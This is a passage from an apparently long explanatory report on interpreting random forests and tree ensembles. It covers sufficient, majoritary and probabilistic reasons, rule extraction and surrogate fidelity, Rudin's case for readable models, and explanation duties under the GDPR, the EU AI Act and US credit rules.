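With Ji and Darwiche's circuits, a program does the slow computation once for the whole forest and can then quickly find reasons for any decision. But the converted circuits can become so large that a lender explaining one decision at a time is probably better off with a solver.

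### Reasons that secure a majority of trees

Audemard and colleagues proposed a type of explanation that is easier to compute, called the majoritary reason. This is a set of facts that guarantees the votes of more than half the trees, each considered separately, and that loses this guarantee if any fact is removed. Checking it is fast because the program can check each tree separately. LionForests uses much the same idea when it keeps just enough paths to guarantee the result.

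Every set of facts that secures a majority of the trees is enough to fix the decision, but it may contain more than it needs. Suppose three trees work as follows:

- Tree 1 approves applicants who have a job and own a home.
- Tree 2 approves applicants who have a job and don't own a home.
- Tree 3 approves everyone who has a job.

An applicant with a job is always approved, because tree 3 and one of the other two trees vote for approval. But that second tree varies, so a job alone guarantees only tree 3's vote. The majoritary reason for an applicant with a job and a home must therefore include the home, even though the applicant would be approved without it.

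Majoritary reasons can in theory be arbitrarily longer than sufficient ones, but in tests on 15 data sets they were usually slightly shorter. The comparison favoured majoritary reasons, because Audemard and colleagues ran the fast method in 50 random orders and kept the shortest result, but computed only one sufficient reason per case. The result is still useful to anyone with limited computing time, since trying 50 orders took little of it.

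Finding the smallest sufficient reason was as hard in practice as the theory suggests. Out of 3,750 cases, the program finished within ten minutes on only ten, all from one data set. It could find the smallest majoritary reason for a forest of 25 trees that predicted whether students would find jobs. For a forest of 85 trees that distinguished handwritten fours from nines using 5,000 features, it ran out of time before finding the smallest one. But after ten seconds it had found majoritary reasons much shorter than the sufficient ones, and it could stop at any point and still return a correct reason.

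The reason lengths in these experiments are counts of threshold tests. The definitions treat each threshold test as a separate yes-or-no feature, so a reason for a loan could list both "income above 30" and "income above 40". Removing such redundant tests would shorten some reasons.

### The nearest change that flips a decision

A rejected applicant may care less about why they were refused than about what would have worked. Suppose the loan forest refuses an applicant with an income of 38 thousand and a debt of 15 thousand. They could get the loan by raising their income above 40 thousand or by reducing their debt to 10 thousand. The change in income is smaller, but paying off 5 thousand may be easier than getting a raise. Which change is nearest therefore depends on how we choose to measure the difficulty of each one.

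An optimisation program can search for the smallest change directly. Its variables describe the changed applicant and the leaf they reach in each tree. Its constraints require that a single set of feature values leads to all those leaves and that the new votes add up to an approval. Further constraints can rule out impossible changes, such as a lower age. This method is called mixed-integer linear programming, and Bassan and colleagues cite work by Parmentier and Vidal from 2021 as an example of using it to explain tree ensembles.

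When such a program finishes, it has also proved that no smaller change exists. Trying a few changes by hand can find one that works, but can't show that it is the smallest. Because the general problem is NP-complete, the proof may take a very long time for some forests.

### When the global question is easier

Explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining one of its decisions, although the reverse seems more natural. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves this for explanations called sufficient reasons. A set of features is a global sufficient reason if any two inputs that agree on those features get the same prediction. For a single tree, finding the smallest such set takes polynomial time, while finding the smallest sufficient reason for one prediction is NP-complete.

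The same reversal occurs for neural networks, though the global task is still hard. For linear models, by contrast, the local task is easy because the weights show how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but finding the smallest set of features that determines every prediction is coNP-complete.

The explanation for trees is that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that settles every decision and from which no feature can be removed. Suppose income and debt together settle every decision, and so do income and age. Take any two applicants with the same income, and imagine a third with that income, the first applicant's debt and the second applicant's age. The third must get the same decision as the first, because they share income and debt, and the same decision as the second, because they share income and age. The first two must therefore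 get the same decision, so income alone is sufficient.

By the same argument, the features that any two global sufficient reasons share are also sufficient. A program can therefore remove unnecessary features in any order and always reach the same set, which is also the smallest sufficient one. For a single prediction, however, the set depends on the order, and there can be a huge number of possible sets.

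In a tree, each check is quick as well. The program compares every pair of leaves that give different answers, and a tree with 1,000 leaves has about half a million pairs in total. If the paths in every compared pair contradict each other on some feature in the set, then any two applicants with the same values for those features get the same decision.

Bassan and colleagues also prove a link between local and global explanations. A local sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason for its input, and by the same argument, a global one must do this for every input. The smallest global sufficient reason consists of exactly those features that can each flip the prediction alone for at least one input.

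For the loan forest, the result is "income and debt". This is correct, but it leaves out the limits in the four-line loan policy and doesn't show whether a high income helps or hurts. In a real forest, almost every feature may change the decision for someone, in which case the smallest set includes nearly every column in the data. The result is more useful when it leaves out a feature, such as gender, because this proves that the feature never directly affects a decision.

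The reversal is therefore real, but it depends heavily on how "global explanation" is defined. Ordyniak and colleagues use the term for a set of facts that guarantees a particular answer, such as "income above 50 guarantees approval", which is one rule in the model's actual policy. Even for a single tree, no algorithm can find the shortest such rule in polynomial time unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

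The original reversal does not make the problem easy for forests either. Checking whether the empty set is a global sufficient reason means deciding whether the forest gives every input the same answer, which is the problem that made checking local reasons hard.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

One way to avoid this difficulty is to accept reasons that are usually right. A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set of features such that, when their values are held fixed, the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) define the global version by averaging this probability over all inputs, which measures how often two random inputs that agree on those features get the same prediction.

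If the 12 cells of the loan forest are equally likely, the figures are as follows.

| Features on which two applicants agree | Chance of the same decision |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Debt group | 58% |
| Income band | 78% |
| Both | 100% |

The figure for income is the average over the four bands. In the lowest and highest bands, everyone gets the same decision. In each of the middle bands, two random applicants get the same decision with probability 5/9. The average is 7/9, or 78%.

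Knowing more about an applicant can lower the probability we assign to the forest's decision. Suppose the forest approves someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 5. If we know nothing about an applicant, the chance of approval is one half. It falls to one third once we know that the income is 35, and rises to 1 only when we also learn the debt. A program that removes facts one at a time can therefore get stuck at a set from which it can't remove any single fact, although removing two at once would work.

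Averaging over all applicants solves this problem. Splitting a group by another feature produces smaller groups that are, on average, at least as uniform as the original, so adding a feature never lowers the overall figure. Removing features one at a time then reliably produces a set in which every remaining feature is needed.

Bassan, Huang and Katz use this to extend the reversal to forests. If the inputs come from a fixed data set, a program can find such a global set in polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, but the corresponding local task remains NP-hard for tree ensembles. If the features are also independent, a program can find a global set whose size is within a known factor of the smallest possible. For a single prediction, no fast method can guarantee any such factor unless P equals NP, which would mean that all NP-complete tasks have fast methods.

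If an explanation only has to be correct with a required probability, we can also no longer count on there being a single answer. In the vote on 21 questions, if the answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, every question is equally informative. If it takes 15 answers to reach the required probability, any 15 will do, so there are 54,264 equally good explanations. The program's tie-breaking rule determines which one it reports.

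Relying on a fixed data set is a more serious weakness. If no two applicants in the data have the same income, each applicant matches only themselves, and income alone appears to determine every decision. Sorting incomes into bands avoids this extreme case, but with enough features most combinations of values will still occur once or not at all. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that such data cover a negligible part of the input space, so the resulting explanation may miss the model's true logic.

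Their own method runs the model on new combinations of feature values. It can find features that matter only together, which a method that adds one feature at a time may miss. They proved that, with high probability, the set it finds is within a chosen margin of the best set of the same size. On nine data sets with 8 to 20 features, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for adding features one at a time. For sets of five features, it took 4 to 41 minutes on the data sets with reported times, while the simpler method took a fraction of a second.

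These tests used neural networks, but the method treats the model as a black box, so it should also work for forests. But it assumes that features are independent, so it may give weight to combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur.

A short list of features can also leave out information that affects the prediction. For a model trained on German credit data, the best three features were the state of the applicant's checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100. Two random applicants who matched on all three still got different predictions 24.7% of the time.

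### Computing a reason and understanding it

Bassan and colleagues call a model computationally interpretable if a program can produce its explanations efficiently, a definition they take from earlier work by Barceló and others. They distinguish this from whether people understand the model. By this definition, a single tree with a million leaves is interpretable for most of the tasks in their table, though nobody could read it. A solver can often explain the decisions of a 100-tree forest in a fraction of a second, but the forest does not meet the definition.

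Results on computational complexity are a poor guide to which models people can understand. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research showing that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. By that standard, a sufficient reason with 36 features is useless to most readers, even if a program can find it quickly.

Even the shortest reason is not always the most helpful. For the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 5, the shortest reason for the approval is "income above 50". If they are about to move to a job that pays 35, "income above 30 and debt at most 10" would be more helpful, because it shows that they would still qualify.

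Computational complexity affects people who have to decide whether to believe an explanation. If a lender claims that certain facts were enough for a refusal, a single applicant with the same facts who got the loan disproves the claim. Similar refusals can't prove it, however many there are, so proving it requires access to the forest itself and a solver that can complete the check.

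## Can a small, readable model take the place of the forest?

A solver can prove why a forest approved one applicant, but a manager who wants to know how the forest treats applicants in general can't read thousands of such proofs. An exact merged tree would help, but for many forests it is too large to read. People therefore use a summary of the forest or a small model that imitates it, or they train a simple model instead of a forest.

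### What averages hide

The most familiar summary ranks the features by importance, as Breiman did for the hepatitis data by shuffling one feature at a time. Another version adds up how much the splits on each feature reduced the error during training. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024) warn in *Forest-ORE* that such rankings don't reveal interactions between features and can be biased when features are correlated. For example, if a forest uses both monthly and annual income, it can still rely on one when the other is shuffled, so each looks less important than income is.

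A ranking also doesn't show whether a high value helps or hurts. A partial dependence plot does. To draw one for debt, a program sets every applicant's debt to the same value *v*, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values:

$$\mathrm{PD}(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\,z_i),$$

where $z_i$ stands for the other features of applicant *i*. If the 12 cells of the loan forest are equally likely, the plot shows an approval rate of 75% for debts up to 10, 50% for debts between 10 and 20, and 25% above that. A reader might conclude that cutting a debt from 25 to 15 improves anyone's chances by 25 percentage points. In fact it gets the loan for everyone with an income between 40 and 50, and changes nothing for anyone else.

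Effects can also cancel out completely when they are averaged. Suppose another lender's model uses only the type of job and the length of the loan, and all four combinations are equally common.

| | Short loan | Long loan |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | Refuse | Approve |
| Self-employed | Approve | Refuse |
| Average approval rate | 50% | 50% |

The partial dependence plot for loan length is flat, as if length made no difference, yet changing the length reverses the decision for every applicant. Shuffling the lengths would change about half the decisions, so length would rank as very important, but the ranking wouldn't show that a long loan helps one group and hurts the other.

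Lundberg and colleagues suggested pooling local explanations instead, by computing Shapley attributions for many people and plotting every one. Here, a long loan gets +0.25 for each salaried applicant and −0.25 for each self-employed one. The average is still zero, but the plot shows two separate groups of points, and coloring them by job type shows what separates them. In their model of mortality, such a plot showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

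This works if the analyst picks the right feature for the colors. When an effect depends on three features at once, coloring by one of them may not separate the points. The plot also inherits the gaps in the attributions, such as the misleading zero for the loan applicant's debt.

Readers cannot predict the forest's decision for a new applicant from these summaries; they need a model, even if it is a small one.

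### Ten rules from 500 trees

Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from their 500-tree ensemble for predicting household income. The rules explained 50% of the variation in new data, compared with 55% for the full ensemble and 28% for a single tree.

Their method treats every node of every tree as the end of a possible rule. Tree A of the loan forest, for example, offers "income above 30" as well as the longer "income above 30 and debt at most 20". If the program picks a node, it can't also pick one further down the same branch. Each rule it picks gets a weight, and the weighted rules add up to a prediction. The program looks for the rules and weights that minimize

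$$\frac12\sum_i\Bigl(y_i-\sum_r w_r\,m_r(x_i)\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_r w_r^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the actual outcome for person *i*, and $m_r(x_i)$ is the average outcome in the rule's node if the person meets the rule's conditions and zero otherwise. The second term discourages large weights. A budget limits the number of rules, or alternatively their total number of conditions.

Much of the work went into the search because the number of possible rule sets is enormous. For an ensemble of 100 trees with three levels, the exact version found the best 20 rules in under two seconds, while a commercial solver hadn't found them after three hours. An approximate version for larger ensembles handled 95,000 nodes in under 30 seconds but doesn't guarantee the best set.

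Allowing rules to stop early mattered a lot. FIRE, the best of the earlier extraction methods tested, keeps every rule at its full length. The new method's R² (the share of variation explained) was about 50% higher than FIRE's with ensembles seven levels deep, and about 8% higher with three levels, where there is less to cut. Across 25 data sets, sets of ten rules typically lost about 10% of the ensemble's R², and sets of 25 rules lost about 5%.

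Liu and colleagues also predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 21,023 admissions and 217 features. A single tree had an R² of 0.21, an ensemble of 1,000 trees had 0.32, and ten extracted rules had 0.31. The rules fit on a scorecard, which starts from the average stay and adds or subtracts days. For instance, it adds 1.86 days if a patient has more than 21 different diagnosis codes and subtracts 1.82 if the patient's peak ventilator pressure stays below a certain level.

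A doctor could check this card. Four of its ten rules count diagnosis codes, so the doctor might ask when the hospital recorded them. Hospitals often complete such codes for billing when a patient leaves. If that happened here, the count would partly be a result of the length of stay, because a long stay gives hospitals more to record. The card makes this possible problem easy to notice, although Liu and colleagues describe the codes as measured at admission, which would rule it out.

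However, the ten rules do not explain the ensemble, because the method fits them to actual outcomes rather than to the ensemble's predictions. The two models may be wrong about different people. If two yes-or-no models are each right 90% of the time, they can disagree on as many as 20% of cases. So a lender that extracted ten good rules should use them to make its decisions. If it kept using the ensemble, the rules it gave applicants as an explanation would describe a different model from the one that made the decision.

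Extracted rules can also overlap or leave gaps. If six rules apply to the same applicant, the reader has to combine all six, and if none apply, the applicant gets a default answer with no reason. Haddouchi and Berrado limit these problems by adding constraints to the search. By default, no more than three rules may apply to any one case, nearly every training case must have at least one, and accuracy must stay above a minimum. They report accuracy competitive with random forests on 36 data sets.

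### Trees and graphs that stand for the forest

Other methods try to preserve the forest's structure. Mairhöfer and colleagues studied artificial representative trees, which a program builds using only splits that occur in the forest. The program starts with every possible one-split tree and measures each one's average distance from the trees in the forest, based on either the trees' predictions or the features they use. It keeps the closest tree, tries every way of adding one more split, and repeats until the average distance no longer falls.

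To apply this procedure to the loan forest, we measure the distance between two trees as the share of the 12 cells in which they disagree. The best single split is "income above 40", which matches tree C exactly and disagrees with each of the other two trees in four cells. No second split lowers the average distance, so the procedure stops there. The representative tree is "approve if income is above 40", which does not use debt. It disagrees with the forest's decisions in two of the 12 cells, because a small average distance to the trees does not guarantee a match with their majority vote.

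The main practical advantage of representative trees is their stability. Mairhöfer and colleagues predicted a measure of blood sugar for 3,683 people and repeated the training on different parts of the data. The representative trees used the same seven features every time. Ordinary trees always used two of those seven, but their other features varied. The ordinary trees predicted slightly better. On 21 other data sets, the two kinds were about equally accurate, except on a few where ordinary trees did slightly better.

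*Decision Predicate Graphs* (Arrighi, Pennella and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the tests instead of choosing a few. Each different test in the forest becomes one node of a graph, however many trees use it. An arrow connects two tests if some training case passes one straight after the other, and is weighted by how often this happens. Standard measures from network analysis pick out the tests that many routes pass through, or groups of tests that lead mostly to one class.

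For five trees trained on the iris data, the graph had 44 nodes in three groups, one for each species. The group for the easiest species had only three nodes, and these were enough to identify it perfectly in the test data. For 100 trees on an artificial problem with four classes and 16 features, the graph had over 14,000 nodes.

For such cases, Arrighi and colleagues offer a shorter description that gives a range of values for each feature in each class. The program collects all the tests that can lead to a class and takes the widest range they allow. With 100 trees, the ranges were nearly the same for every class. The first feature's range, for example, ran from −5.87 to 5.74 for one class and from −5.79 to 5.72 for another.

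The ranges can be wrong as well as vague. When tree B in the loan forest tests debt first, the range for approval is an income above 30 and a debt above 10 and up to 20. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 5 gets the loan despite falling outside this range, and one with an income of 35 and a debt of 15 is refused despite falling inside it. Each limit comes from a real test, but the program no longer records which tests belong together.

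| Replacement | Size | Accuracy | Agreement with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' rules (household income) | 10 rules instead of 32,000 | R² of 0.50, compared with 0.55 for the ensemble | Not the aim, since the rules fit actual incomes |
| Mairhöfer and colleagues' tree (blood sugar) | 4 leaves in their illustration | Slightly worse than an ordinary tree; no comparison with a forest | Not the aim, since they tested the tree against actual outcomes |
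| Arrighi and colleagues' graph (100 trees) | Over 14,000 nodes | The forest was right 66% of the time; the graph makes no predictions of its own | Nothing to compare |

### Why 95% fidelity can mislead

A surrogate tree is a single decision tree trained to reproduce the forest's predictions on a large set of inputs. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which their predictions match.

A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still fail for particular outcomes or groups. If a forest approves 95% of applicants, the surrogate "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 95% and explains none of the refusals. If the forest refuses 10% of applicants, a surrogate with 95% fidelity could disagree with the forest on half of those refusals. The disagreements may also fall mainly on one group. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, a surrogate with 95% fidelity could disagree with the forest on every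 one of them. Reporting fidelity separately for refusals and for each group would reveal these problems, provided someone has thought of the right groups.

A surrogate can mislead an applicant even when it correctly predicts the forest's decision about them. Suppose the surrogate for the loan forest is "approve if income is above 40", and only 5% of applicants fall in the two cells where it is wrong. An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15 is among the other 95%. The surrogate correctly predicts that they get the loan, but it implies that their debt doesn't matter. If they borrow another 10, they move into one of the two cells and lose the loan. Fidelity measures how often the surrogate agrees with the forest on applicants as they are now, but someone using the surrogate to plan a change needs the two to agree on their situation after the change.

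Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. The same surrogate has a fidelity of only 83% on a set that gives all 12 cells equal weight. Both numbers are correct, but a lender could choose to report the higher one.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that trying to explain a black box is a mistake when the stakes are high, and that people should use a model they can understand instead. Her argument depends on two claims about explanations and accuracy.

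Rudin first claims that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful. If an explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the people who receive it can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

This is a strong objection to surrogates, but it doesn't apply in the same way to proven explanations of single decisions. The rule "Anyone with an income above 40 and a debt of at most 20 gets the loan" holds for the loan forest without exception. It is simpler than the forest because it covers fewer applicants, not because it is less accurate. But a proven explanation may have too many conditions to be useful, and it doesn't show how the forest treats everyone else.

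Rudin's other claim is that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the features are meaningful. Her reasoning is that a data set usually allows many models of similar accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, they don't know how much accuracy they would lose by using one. The paper also says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, which puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to use one.

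Someone could accept the claim about unfaithful explanations and still choose the forest if it were much more accurate. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model that misses fewer tumors, even if nobody can read it. So the argument depends heavily on how large the difference in accuracy is.

### How much accuracy a simple model loses

On the household income data, the ensemble explained almost twice as much of the variation as the single tree, but ten rules closed most of that gap, as they did for the intensive care data. A simple and fairly accurate model therefore existed, though the ordinary way of growing a tree did not find it. So the tree's lower accuracy is not clear evidence against Rudin.

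Liu and colleagues still had to train the ensemble first to find the rules. They also tested three ways of building a similarly small model without extracting rules, including training a tree to imitate the ensemble. On average, these models did worse than the extracted rules at every size from five to 30 rules. This supports Rudin's advice about which model to use but not necessarily about how to get it, since a forest may be worth training even if only the small model is kept.

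Other comparisons suggest that the loss in accuracy is often modest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks in drug research, in which ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but only by a limited amount. It also cites a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that didn't find simple models inherently easier to explain.

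Optimal sparse trees aim to improve on ordinary trees by searching for the best tree as a whole, instead of choosing one split at a time. The search balances errors against the number of leaves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared these trees with ordinary trees and other readable models on 79 yes-or-no classification problems. The optimal trees had far fewer nodes, which made them easier to read, but they were slightly less accurate than ordinary trees and took roughly 100 times as long to train.

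In the same benchmark, the choice of model mattered more on the 137 data sets with numerical outcomes than on the classification problems, where most of the models performed so similarly that their rankings overlapped. On the numerical outcomes, single trees did clearly worse than the best readable models, so comparing a forest with a single tree can exaggerate how much less accurate readable models are.

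The benchmark did not include a random forest or an ordinary boosted ensemble, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model instead. It found that the characteristics of a classification data set, such as its size or how much the classes overlap, were little help in predicting which readable model would do best. A lender therefore has to train a simple model on its own data to find out whether it is good enough, as Rudin recommends.

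### Ensembles that can be read as curves

The most accurate model in the benchmark overall was the explainable boosting machine, which is itself an ensemble of trees. Unlike in an ordinary boosted ensemble, each tree uses only one feature, or sometimes a pair. The trees that use only income add up to a single curve showing how many points each income contributes to the score. The curves for all the features add up to the prediction. Models of this form are called additive models.

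Restricting each tree to one feature prevents the growth in the number of cells that makes other ensembles unreadable. With 20 features and nine thresholds for each, an ordinary ensemble can divide the input space into 10^20 cells, each with its own prediction. An additive model with the same thresholds needs only 200 numbers, ten for each feature.

The loan forest happens to be equivalent to an additive model:

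| Income | Points | Debt | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30 | 0 | At most 10 | 2 |
| Above 30, up to 40 | 1 | Above 10, up to 20 | 1 |
| Above 40, up to 50 | 2 | Above 20 | 0 |
| Above 50 | 3 | | |

Anyone with at least three points gets the loan. These seven numbers reproduce the forest's decision in all 12 cells, so here a readable model can replace the forest.

No points system that scores each feature separately can reproduce the decisions of the lender who treats salaried and self-employed applicants in opposite ways. This lender approves salaried applicants with long loans and self-employed applicants with short ones, and refuses the other two combinations. Each job type and each loan length appears once among the approved combinations and once among the refused ones, so the two approved scores must add up to the same total as the two refused scores. That is impossible if both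 approved combinations reach the threshold and both refused ones fall short. Adding a term for the pair of features solves the problem, but replaces two curves with a two-way table. If the pattern depended on three features at once, terms for pairs wouldn't be enough.

Real data often seem to contain few patterns of this kind, or only weak ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared modern additive models with black boxes, and the 2026 benchmark describes its results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. An earlier comparison of five additive models with six traditional ones found much the same, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) considers explainable boosting machines competitive with random forests and XGBoost, but its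 figures are weaker evidence because they come from the documentation of the software that provides these machines.

If these results hold up, additive models support Rudin's argument better than small trees do. But Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that their plots for pairs of features are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against what experts know. Koike's alternative limits each pair to a single smooth hill, which can be steeper on one side than the other. On six data sets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them.

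Additive models that predict about equally well can also have quite different curves. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) illustrates this with forecasts of bike-share demand, and suggests choosing among such models to suit the individual user. That is reasonable if the user only needs to follow the model's predictions. A city planner who wants to know how weather affects cycling has more reason to worry, because an equally accurate model might have led to a different answer.

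## What do affected people, operators and regulators need to be told?

A refused applicant mostly wants to know about that one decision, while a regulator has to judge how the lender treats all applicants. The table groups the main questions by whether they concern one decision or the whole model.

| Who asks | Question | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant or patient | Why did I get this answer? | One decision |
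| Applicant or patient | Was it a mistake? | One decision if the data were wrong, the whole model if the rule is wrong |
| Applicant or patient | What would change it? | One decision and the cases close to it |
| Loan officer or doctor | When should I distrust the output? | The whole model first, then the case at hand |
| Developer | Where are the faults? | The whole model, though single cases often reveal them |
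| Regulator | Is the model lawful for everyone? | The whole model |

The information needed to find a mistake depends on whether the mistake is in the applicant's data or in the model. Suppose a clerk enters an income of 28 for someone who earns 38 and owes 5, all in thousands. The loan forest refuses the loan, and a copy of the data is enough to expose the error. But if the applicant's data are right and the income limit of 30 comes from a handful of odd cases in the training data, even a perfect explanation of that one refusal won't reveal the problem.

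A loan officer needs both the trees' vote on the current case and a record of many past cases. A two-to-one vote is a warning sign, but only the record can show how often such votes turn out badly.

### What the stakeholder studies add

Markus Langer and colleagues reviewed such demands in *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021). They distinguished users, developers, affected people, regulators and deployers (the organizations that put a system to use). They also separated wanting a system to be fair from wanting to be able to tell whether it is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes them as saying that people "want to know or be able to assess" whether a system has the property they care about. An explanation directly helps only with this assessment, so a regulator who learns that a model is unfair still has to get someone to change it.

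The same person's questions can change over time. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of uses in construction, a manager starting to use a tool that assesses safety risks would most likely want an overview of the system first. After a month on site, the manager would probably care more about why the tool flagged a particular scaffold.

Some questions cannot be answered from the model itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* lists questions that engineers ask, including how the developers tested the model and on which data. A merged tree that reproduced a forest perfectly would contain no record of those tests, so even complete global interpretability would not replace documentation.

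In *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) describe a day-long workshop they organized for academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers. They held it because little work had gone into helping these groups talk to each other. For an earlier study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), researchers interviewed about 30 people at some 20 organizations about how they used explanations. Most of the explanations went to engineers who were debugging the model, and few reached the people it affected.

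One way to close that gap is to start from what the recipient is trying to do. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes a framework by Suresh and colleagues in which a small task, such as seeing how a feature influences the output, contributes to an objective such as compliance, which contributes to a goal such as trust. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) applies similar thinking to the EU's AI Act and argues that only explanations designed around their recipients can connect their needs with the Act's requirements.

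*Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) warns that an accurate description of how a model produced its output may still mean nothing to people who know little about AI. European law now addresses this problem.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person significantly affected by a company's purely automated decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

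The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her any more because of trade secrets. It had given her little more than a score and the statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting".

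D&B lost in 2019 but supplied no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, and CK went to court to have the ruling enforced. Strangely, the information D&B had already sent her showed very good credit standing.

The Vienna court asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, D&B would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year.

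The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of the calculation was no excuse for failing to explain it. For profiling like D&B's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

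A lender therefore can't satisfy the GDPR by handing over a forest's 500 trees, or a log of the 5,000 tests behind one prediction. A surrogate is also risky, because it only imitates the forest, so its rule is hard to describe as the one "actually applied". A contrastive explanation fits the Court's suggestion well.

Suppose the loan forest automatically refuses someone with an income of 38 and a debt of 15. The lender could write:

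> We refused your application automatically, using your income (38,000) and your debt (15,000). We check each application against three sets of rules, and it must pass at least two to be approved. Yours passed only one. We would have approved it if your income had been above 40,000 with the same debt, or if your debt had been 10,000 or less with the same income.

This notice is probably enough under the judgment, although a national court would have to decide. It gives the applicant the reason for the refusal, the data to check, and two changes that would each have worked. But it covers only one change at a time. If the applicant finds a job that pays 45 and takes out a car loan that brings their debt to 25, the forest will refuse them again. The notice also leaves out that debt stops mattering above an income of 50. With 20 features instead of two, the lender would have to find the possible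 changes, which can require a solver, and then choose which of them to mention.

The applicant can't verify the notice either. The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to see other people's scores for that kind of check, but the scores are those people's personal data. The Court ruled that when a company believes the information contains such data or trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A lender therefore can't refuse an explanation just by calling its forest secret, but the applicant may have to trust an authority or court that has seen more of the information.

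### Two levels in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats individual decisions and the whole system separately. Under Article 86, a person who is subject to a significant adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those used for credit scoring. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that are not fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It therefore adds most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help.

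If a loan officer had reviewed the same refusal, the bank's answer might be:

> A scoring model recommended refusing your application, mainly because of your income and debt. A loan officer checked your documents, agreed with the recommendation and made the decision.

The applicant now knows who decided and roughly why. The answer leaves out the limits of 40 and 10. Article 86 does not expressly require the bank to say what would have changed the outcome.

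The duties about the whole system fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops it. Article 11 requires technical documentation, including the system's general logic, its main design choices, its data and its tests. Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, covering matters such as the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and input data. For the loan forest, with invented figures, the instructions might include:

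> Use this model only for personal loans. Enter income and debt in thousands. In tests, 88% of predictions were correct overall, but only 79% were correct for self-employed applicants. Predictions are unreliable for people unlike those in the training data, such as those with very high incomes and very large debts. Send every application with a two-to-one vote to a senior officer.

This answers much of the loan officer's question about when to distrust the output. The line about thousands would also have helped the clerk who typed 45,000 instead of 45. But the instructions don't explain any particular refusal, and they don't contain the four-line loan policy. A provider of a large forest could probably describe its "general logic" by explaining how forests vote and which features matter most, even if nobody had the functional transparency that Creel describes. The documentation required by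 the Act therefore covers the whole model, but doesn't necessarily help people understand what it has learned.

Most of this isn't binding yet. The high-risk duties for credit and other uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation issued a week before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Those sections include Articles 11 and 13.

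Article 86 is in a later chapter, so as written, it has applied since August 2026. But it gives rights only to people affected by decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed part. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027. Until a court decides, refused applicants in the EU have a stronger legal basis for a claim under the GDPR.

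### Stating reasons in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before random forests existed. The current rule is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

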